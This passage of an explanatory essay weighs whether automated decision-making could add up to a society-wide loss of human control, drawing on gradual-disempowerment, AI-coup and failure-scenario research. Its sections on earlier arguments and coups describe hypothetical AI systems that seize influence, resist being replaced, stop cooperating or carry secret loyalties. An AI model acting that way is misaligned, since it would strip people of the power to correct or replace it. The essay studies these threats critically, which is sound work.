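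The invented figures used earlier for the five steps of correction make the disagreement more precise. Of 1,000 wrong decisions, the institution corrected 151. If an AI advocate raised the chance of success from 70% to 90% at the contact step and from 60% to 90% at the explanation step, the institution would correct 292. Now suppose only one official in twenty has the authority to change a decision, instead of one in two. The institution would then correct 15 decisions without the advocate and 29 with it. The advocate nearly doubles the number of corrections in both cases, but it adds 141 in the first and 14 in the second.

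Optimists and sceptics can both be right, about different institutions. The optimists have the better argument about insurers who reverse four appeals in five, because someone at the end of that process clearly has authority. The sceptics have the better argument about an office like Ben's, unless the advocate can take the case to someone who can overrule the adviser. Sometimes it can, since Universal Credit claimants can go to a tribunal. An advocate used by thousands of people could also detect that they all have the same problem. Under Robodebt, a shared tool could have passed the winning argument from one appellant to the next, even though the tribunal's rulings stayed unpublished.

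An experiment could settle much of this. An agency or insurer could choose offices at random, offer an AI advocate to everyone with a refused claim in those offices, and check six months later how many people there and in the other offices had the decision changed and kept it changed. It would have to count everyone who got the offer, whether or not they used it, because the people who use the tool may be the most determined. If only some claimants in an office had an advocate, their longer letters would delay the other claimants' cases and make the tool look better than it is.

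The agency could test the sceptics' claim by letting front-line staff override the software in half of the offices with advocates and half of those without. If the advocates produce many more corrections only where staff can override the software, then staff's lack of authority is what limits corrections elsewhere. The agency should also recheck a random sample of the decisions that changed on appeal, because a persuasive program might win appeals that should have failed.

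## Could individual losses of control add up to a loss for society as a whole?

An agency that discovered its front-line staff had too little authority could give them more, and voters, judges and journalists usually provide some reason to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that those reasons could fade without anyone seizing power. In their scenario, companies, ministries and households each hand over a little more work because AI does it better or more cheaply, until people lose their influence over the institutions they depend on and have no way to regain it.

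This is a much broader claim than that Ben could not get his earnings corrected. It is a hypothesis about a future in which AI can do nearly everything people now do, so no existing case can prove it. We can still check whether each step in the argument follows from the one before, and whether anything similar has already happened.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people tolerably well today. One is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. The other is that institutions need people's labour and money. A government that let its population go hungry and uneducated would soon run short of workers, soldiers and taxes, regardless of its constitution. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society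 has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies therefore have to offer things that people want, and people can mostly afford them because other companies need their work. If AI did that work, people would earn less, and companies would have less reason to offer what people want. A strike would do little harm to an employer who could manage without the strikers, and a boycott would matter less if customers had less of the money. A company could not easily hold back, because rivals that let AI decide without waiting for a human would be faster and cheaper.

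People might still live well after such a loss. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people have a good income from shares or state payments but little say in what the economy is for. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Owning shares may not protect people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, though, so the example is better evidence that shareholders could lose influence than that they could also lose their wealth.

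### A state that lives off machines

The part of the argument about the state applies most directly to people like Ben. Kulveit and colleagues consider three things governments now get from their citizens: taxes, staff for the army and police, and the people who make the law work.

Governments that needed their citizens' money and labour had to offer something in return. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Even autocracies have had to educate their workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A "rentier state" gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it needs little from ordinary taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of generals and rich families. Governments could come to rely on profits from AI in the same way.

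A formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows how far taxes on work could fall. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, give the most that a government could raise from such taxes, as a share of the economy, as

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly the taxable base of work responds. With *ε* set at 1 for illustration, the ceiling is 37.5% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, roughly as in the United States today. It drops to about 17% when the share is 80%, and to under 5% when it is 95%. A government would therefore need other sources of money long before everyone stopped working.

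Oil wealth does not always lead to authoritarian rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that growing reliance on natural resources generally did not. A country with strong courts and parties might therefore remain democratic while taking in AI profits, as Norway did with oil money. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and people staff the country's ministries and army, so even oil states do not show what would happen if a government needed almost no one's work or taxes.

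Soldiers and police officers limit a government because they come from the population it rules. If it treats that population badly enough, they may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow it. Automated weapons and surveillance would reduce the number of people whose loyalty a government needs, and might let it detect protest movements before they grow.

A loss of control over the law could be harder to notice. People now write, interpret and enforce laws, using some judgement. If AI took over much of this work, the rules could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Timothy struggled for weeks to get an explanation of even a simple Universal Credit rule, which divided his rent by two.

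Governments still have good reasons to replace officials with software. They compete with other states, and software is cheaper, takes no bribes and builds no rival power base. A government may also count it as an advantage that software raises no objections of conscience unless someone designs it to. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and oversight boards to survive for a long time in such a state, but to have less and less effect on the systems that carry out policy.

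### How the problem spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society may not be able to rescue a failing one, because influence between them can run either way. The state can regulate companies and the press can expose the state, but companies can also influence the state and the public. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes.

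Fixing a problem in one place can also move it elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but everyone now relies on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose shows how hard this is to avoid. Governments would add a surcharge to what AI companies charge customers for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. Yet it would make the state more reliant on AI for revenue, which by their own account is what undermines that incentive. Taxing only final consumption would help a little, because the government would then want people to have money to spend. But if people got that money from the government,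 it would largely be taxing its own payments.

The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat material could keep a harmful idea circulating without a thriving community of believers. Kulveit and colleagues don't think human culture would necessarily wither. They compare its possible future to the current position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of expression than ever but little influence on the states around them.

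### Earlier versions of the argument

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He predicted that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this "could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force might reduce reported crimes without preventing crime. Services Australia provided a small example without AI when it counted calls that ended in a congestion message as "handled". The second half of Christiano's essay describes a more violent failure, in which systems that try to expand their own influence come to dominate and then suddenly stop cooperating.

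In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. He imagined delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". Nearly everyone doing anything in the world would then be one of them, and they would not want anyone to undo the change. People would therefore face resistance from the AI systems as well as the difficulty of rehiring staff and relearning skills. This scenario assumes that the systems have preferences about being replaced and act on them, whereas an ordinary benefits calculator has no preferences.

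In 2023, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because people are too slow, until the whole network can run without human workers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This is his personal judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against.

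### Officials who can say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a faster route, in which a few people use AI to take power. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to process the orders, and enough of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI systems that obey the president do the work of these soldiers and officials, the president no longer needs their consent. The paper also warns that somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or keep the most powerful ones for a small group.

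Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, each with a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If copies of a single AI model with the same 2% chance of refusing fill all 100 posts and behave alike, the chance of any refusal is still 2%.

Real officials are less independent than that, and one refusal seldom stops anything, so officials' consciences often fail to protect benefit claimants. In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, most officials went along with the policy, and Sandra Palmen's memo did not stop it.

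However, officials who object can still tell outsiders what they have seen. For instance, NRC relied on people close to the assessments when it reported that many Dutch parents had wrongly received compensation. An office without staff has nobody who could call a journalist. It may have better records, but outsiders may have to go to court to see them, as the subpostmasters did for Fujitsu's error logs.

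AI systems could in principle refuse to help with a coup more reliably than human officials, because they have no job or pension to lose. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that follow the law and refuse such requests. But whoever controls a system's training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas a ruler has to persuade, frighten or replace officials one by one. The protection therefore depends on who may change the model and whether outsiders can check the changes.

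### From one wrong decision to a whole society

The failures of automated systems so far do not show that individual losses of control add up to a loss for society as a whole. People outside the institutions responsible ended most of those failures, including Robodebt and the Post Office Horizon scandal. Legal aid lawyers stopped the Arkansas algorithm, and journalists and members of parliament exposed the Dutch tax authority's failures. HMRC changed its child benefit checks within weeks of problems appearing. The outsiders were often very slow, but the institutions eventually gave way.

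In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must show how those remedies would disappear as well. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no new data.

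Society could suffer more of these failures without losing its ability to correct them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments and companies introduce ten seriously faulty systems a year, and that outsiders each year stop a quarter of those in use. The number in use levels off at 40, because a quarter of 40 is ten. If automation doubles the number of new failures, the total levels off at 80. The faulty systems then do twice as much harm, but outsiders still stop a quarter of them each year.

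The result changes if the outsiders have a fixed capacity. If judges, journalists and auditors can stop at most 15 faulty systems a year, they can cope with ten new ones a year, but with 20 the total grows by five every year and never levels off. Whether cases like Ben's add up to a loss of control for society therefore depends less on how many people are in his position than on whether the outsiders can keep up and whether institutions still obey them.

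### Are the outsiders getting weaker?

AI seems to be creating work for judges faster than it saves any. The database of rulings about invented citations is growing, and so is the caseload of Australia's employment tribunal. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that members of their own staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained serious errors. Lawyers in the cases spotted the problems, and the judges withdrew the faulty versions. That check relied on each side having a lawyer who read the ruling closely, and few benefit claimants have one. Judges can still find out how automated systems work, at least in part, as the disclosure order against UnitedHealth showed.

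Public watchdogs have had a mixed two years, and budgets and presidents seem to have influenced their effectiveness far more than AI or other software. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside American government departments. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. New York's overstretched consumer agency is due to grow, and official auditors still published unflattering findings about HMRC's child benefit checks and Social Security's telephone waits.

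AI seems to be hurting the press, at least commercially. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. News sites that depend on advertising and subscriptions need those clicks. People may also get a worse account of the news. In a test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC later that year, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news.

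Even so, journalists have been able to get some banned Meta users their accounts back. Pew's comparison is also limited, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of questions more than others, and many of the searches had nothing to do with news. The financial threat is real, but it began long before AI, when advertising moved to search engines and social networks.

This evidence modestly supports the idea that AI adds to the outsiders' workload and takes some of their income, but it offers almost no support for the idea that institutions can now safely ignore them.

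### Why the drift might stop

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be about as important as electricity and to take decades to spread. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. A laboratory can release a better model in months, but a hospital or ministry has to change its procedures, satisfy its regulators and retrain its staff before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor think more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

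They also doubt that competition always puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Uber and Cruise both gave up on self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded. That is a fair point about machines that injure strangers in the street when they fail, but a wrongly stopped benefit or a lost account usually harms one household in private. As the 70-cent chatbot savings suggested, a company can still profit even if it loses the few customers it treats worst.

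Slow adoption may also be a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues than it seems, since their scenario doesn't need a sudden jump in what AI can do. AI systems have improved quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in spring 2025, but the essay's argument was about how fast organisations change. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will still have necessary work at the end of the process. If that work is supervision, the evidence about tired reviewers becomes important, because a person who approves everything she sees has a job even though the institution doesn't really need her judgement.

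Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, saying that accounts like this one contain only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. People who lost their livelihoods to machines have organised, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects such movements to grow and people with a stake in AI to organise against them. He uses "social singularity" for the moment when the reaction to AI that people expect becomes strong enough to change which AI they get.

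He also expects countries to develop differently. The European Union has stricter regulation and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about political conflict, but he overstates the point. They do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and they propose ways to strengthen human influence. Some of his examples also weaken his case. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that their direct impact was short-lived. Conflict might even speed up the process, because governments that fear each other or their own citizens have more reason to automate their armies and police. On differences between countries, Kulveit and colleagues answer that if only some hold back, the most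 powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least say.

The two accounts probably differ most on timing. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, unrest that comes late may fail because by then the state no longer needs the people protesting.

The simplest objection is that politicians want to win elections, which gives them a reason to care about people who aren't economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefit affair, and the British parliament quashed the subpostmasters' convictions within months of a popular television drama about the scandal.

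Pensioners' influence is strong evidence that influence doesn't depend on work alone. But when pensioners vote, other people run the count, enforce the result and would object if the government ignored it. Pensioners also have children who work and pay taxes. Their example shows that one group can keep its influence without working while most other people still work, but not what would happen if hardly anyone did. If votes are binding because officials can refuse orders, then automating the army, the police and election administration poses the greatest danger, far more than automating benefit calculations.

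### What each side should expect to see

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would be useful, but they mostly measure how much people have delegated. A country could leave 80% of its work to AI and still change course after an election. Legislation was also getting longer well before anyone used AI to draft it.

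Better signs would show whether people can still make institutions change:

| What to measure | If people are losing influence | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first public complaints about a faulty system to its correction | Gets longer as automation spreads | Stays the same or gets shorter |
| Court orders that agencies carry out on time | Fall, because nobody can change the system | Hold steady |
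| Support for people without jobs or shares | Shrinks even where most voters want to keep it | Follows what voters want |
| Army, police and election posts whose holders can refuse an order | Disappear without any substitute | Survive, or give way to systems that outsiders can inspect |
| Attempts to take work back from AI | Fail more often, even with money and political backing | Succeed, at a cost |

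The Dutch government is already failing to carry out court orders on time in the childcare benefit affair, but the cause is a shortage of people to assess complicated claims. To separate the effects of automation from those of ordinary incompetence, researchers would have to compare heavily automated offices with similar ones that still rely on staff.

Governments could also test whether they can still change their automated systems. Each year, a parliament could pick twenty systems at random, order a small change to one rule in each, and publish how long the change took and whether it worked. If an agency needed a year to change one rule, the test would reveal the problem before it harmed anyone. The test would reveal less about a government that wanted to escape control, because it could make the small changes promptly and resist important ones.

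The differences between countries that Jedlička describes should make comparison easier. If some countries automate their administration and police much faster than others, researchers will have something like a larger version of Indiana's accidental experiment, and could see whether voters in the faster countries get their way less often than before. They would need to start measuring each government's responsiveness now, to have a record from before the change.
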